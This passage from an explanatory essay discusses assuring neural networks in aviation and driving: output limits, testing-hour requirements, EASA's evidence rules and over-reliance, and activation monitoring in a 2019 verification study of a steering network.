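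This only helps if the limit is safe in every situation. At motorway speed, steering a steady 5 degrees in the wrong direction could take the car into the next lane. For some tasks, no simple limit exists. If a camera system fails to detect a helicopter, ordinary code can't correct the error, because nobody could write ordinary code that finds helicopters in images. A second sensor can help, such as a receiver for the position signals that many aircraft broadcast, but some aircraft don't broadcast any.

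Limiting the harm a component can cause also reduces the testing it needs. For large aircraft, regulators typically accept a major failure about once in 100,000 flight hours and a catastrophic one about once in a billion. To show the first rate with 95% confidence, a developer needs about 300,000 representative hours without a failure, which a fleet or a good simulator could provide. Showing the second would take about 3 billion hours, or roughly 340,000 years. DO-178C avoids such calculations by not assigning failure rates to software. The draft standard for learned components can't avoid them entirely, because it treats safety as performance above a threshold with an accepted rate of error, but the cap at level C keeps the required evidence feasible to collect.

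EASA similarly ties the evidence it requires to how much people rely on a system. A tool may need no qualification if people fully and independently verify its output. But the agency warns that operators may trust a system too much and that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. A pilot who has flown for a year with a reliable traffic detector may look out of the window less often. The pilot then relies on the network more than when it was certified, although its weights and approval have not changed.

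The June 2026 draft would also let EASA accept less evidence for a system that demonstrably makes flying safer overall, which the essay calls a "net safety benefit". EASA could lower the system's required assurance level by one step, though never for the most catastrophic failures. This is reasonable, since refusing a useful warning system also leads to deaths. However, the developer would have to show the benefit with the same kind of performance data that the lower level allows to be less thorough.

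A safeguard can also monitor the network's internal activations. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2019) examines a network that Audi had built to work out from camera images where a car should go next, and that ran as a standby for another system. The researchers wanted to prove that its output would never steer the car far to the left when the road bends right. Nobody can write "the road bends right" as a formula about pixels, so they trained a small classifier to recognise such bends from the activations near the output. They then had to verify only the last few layers.

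The proof assumes that these activations stay within the range seen in the training data, and a monitor in the car checks this. If a unit's activation always lay between −0.1 and 0.6 in training and reaches 0.8 on the road, the monitor warns that the proof no longer applies. Under this assumption, the researchers proved that the network never suggests steering far left on a right-hand bend. They could not prove that it never suggests going straight on, which might be just as dangerous. The proof also does not cover bends that the classifier fails to recognise.

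The researchers also found, without setting out to, that a classifier trained by the same method to recognise vehicles in adjacent lanes did little better than chance. They suggest that the network's last layers had discarded this information because it was unrelated to the output. If so, the network can't take those vehicles into account when it computes a path, and another part of the car has to.

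As with the safeguards for language models, that other part adds little if it fails in the same situations as the network. Zhang and Li reviewed 83 studies from 2011 to 2018 on testing and verifying networks in safety-critical control. None focused on defending against failures with a common cause.
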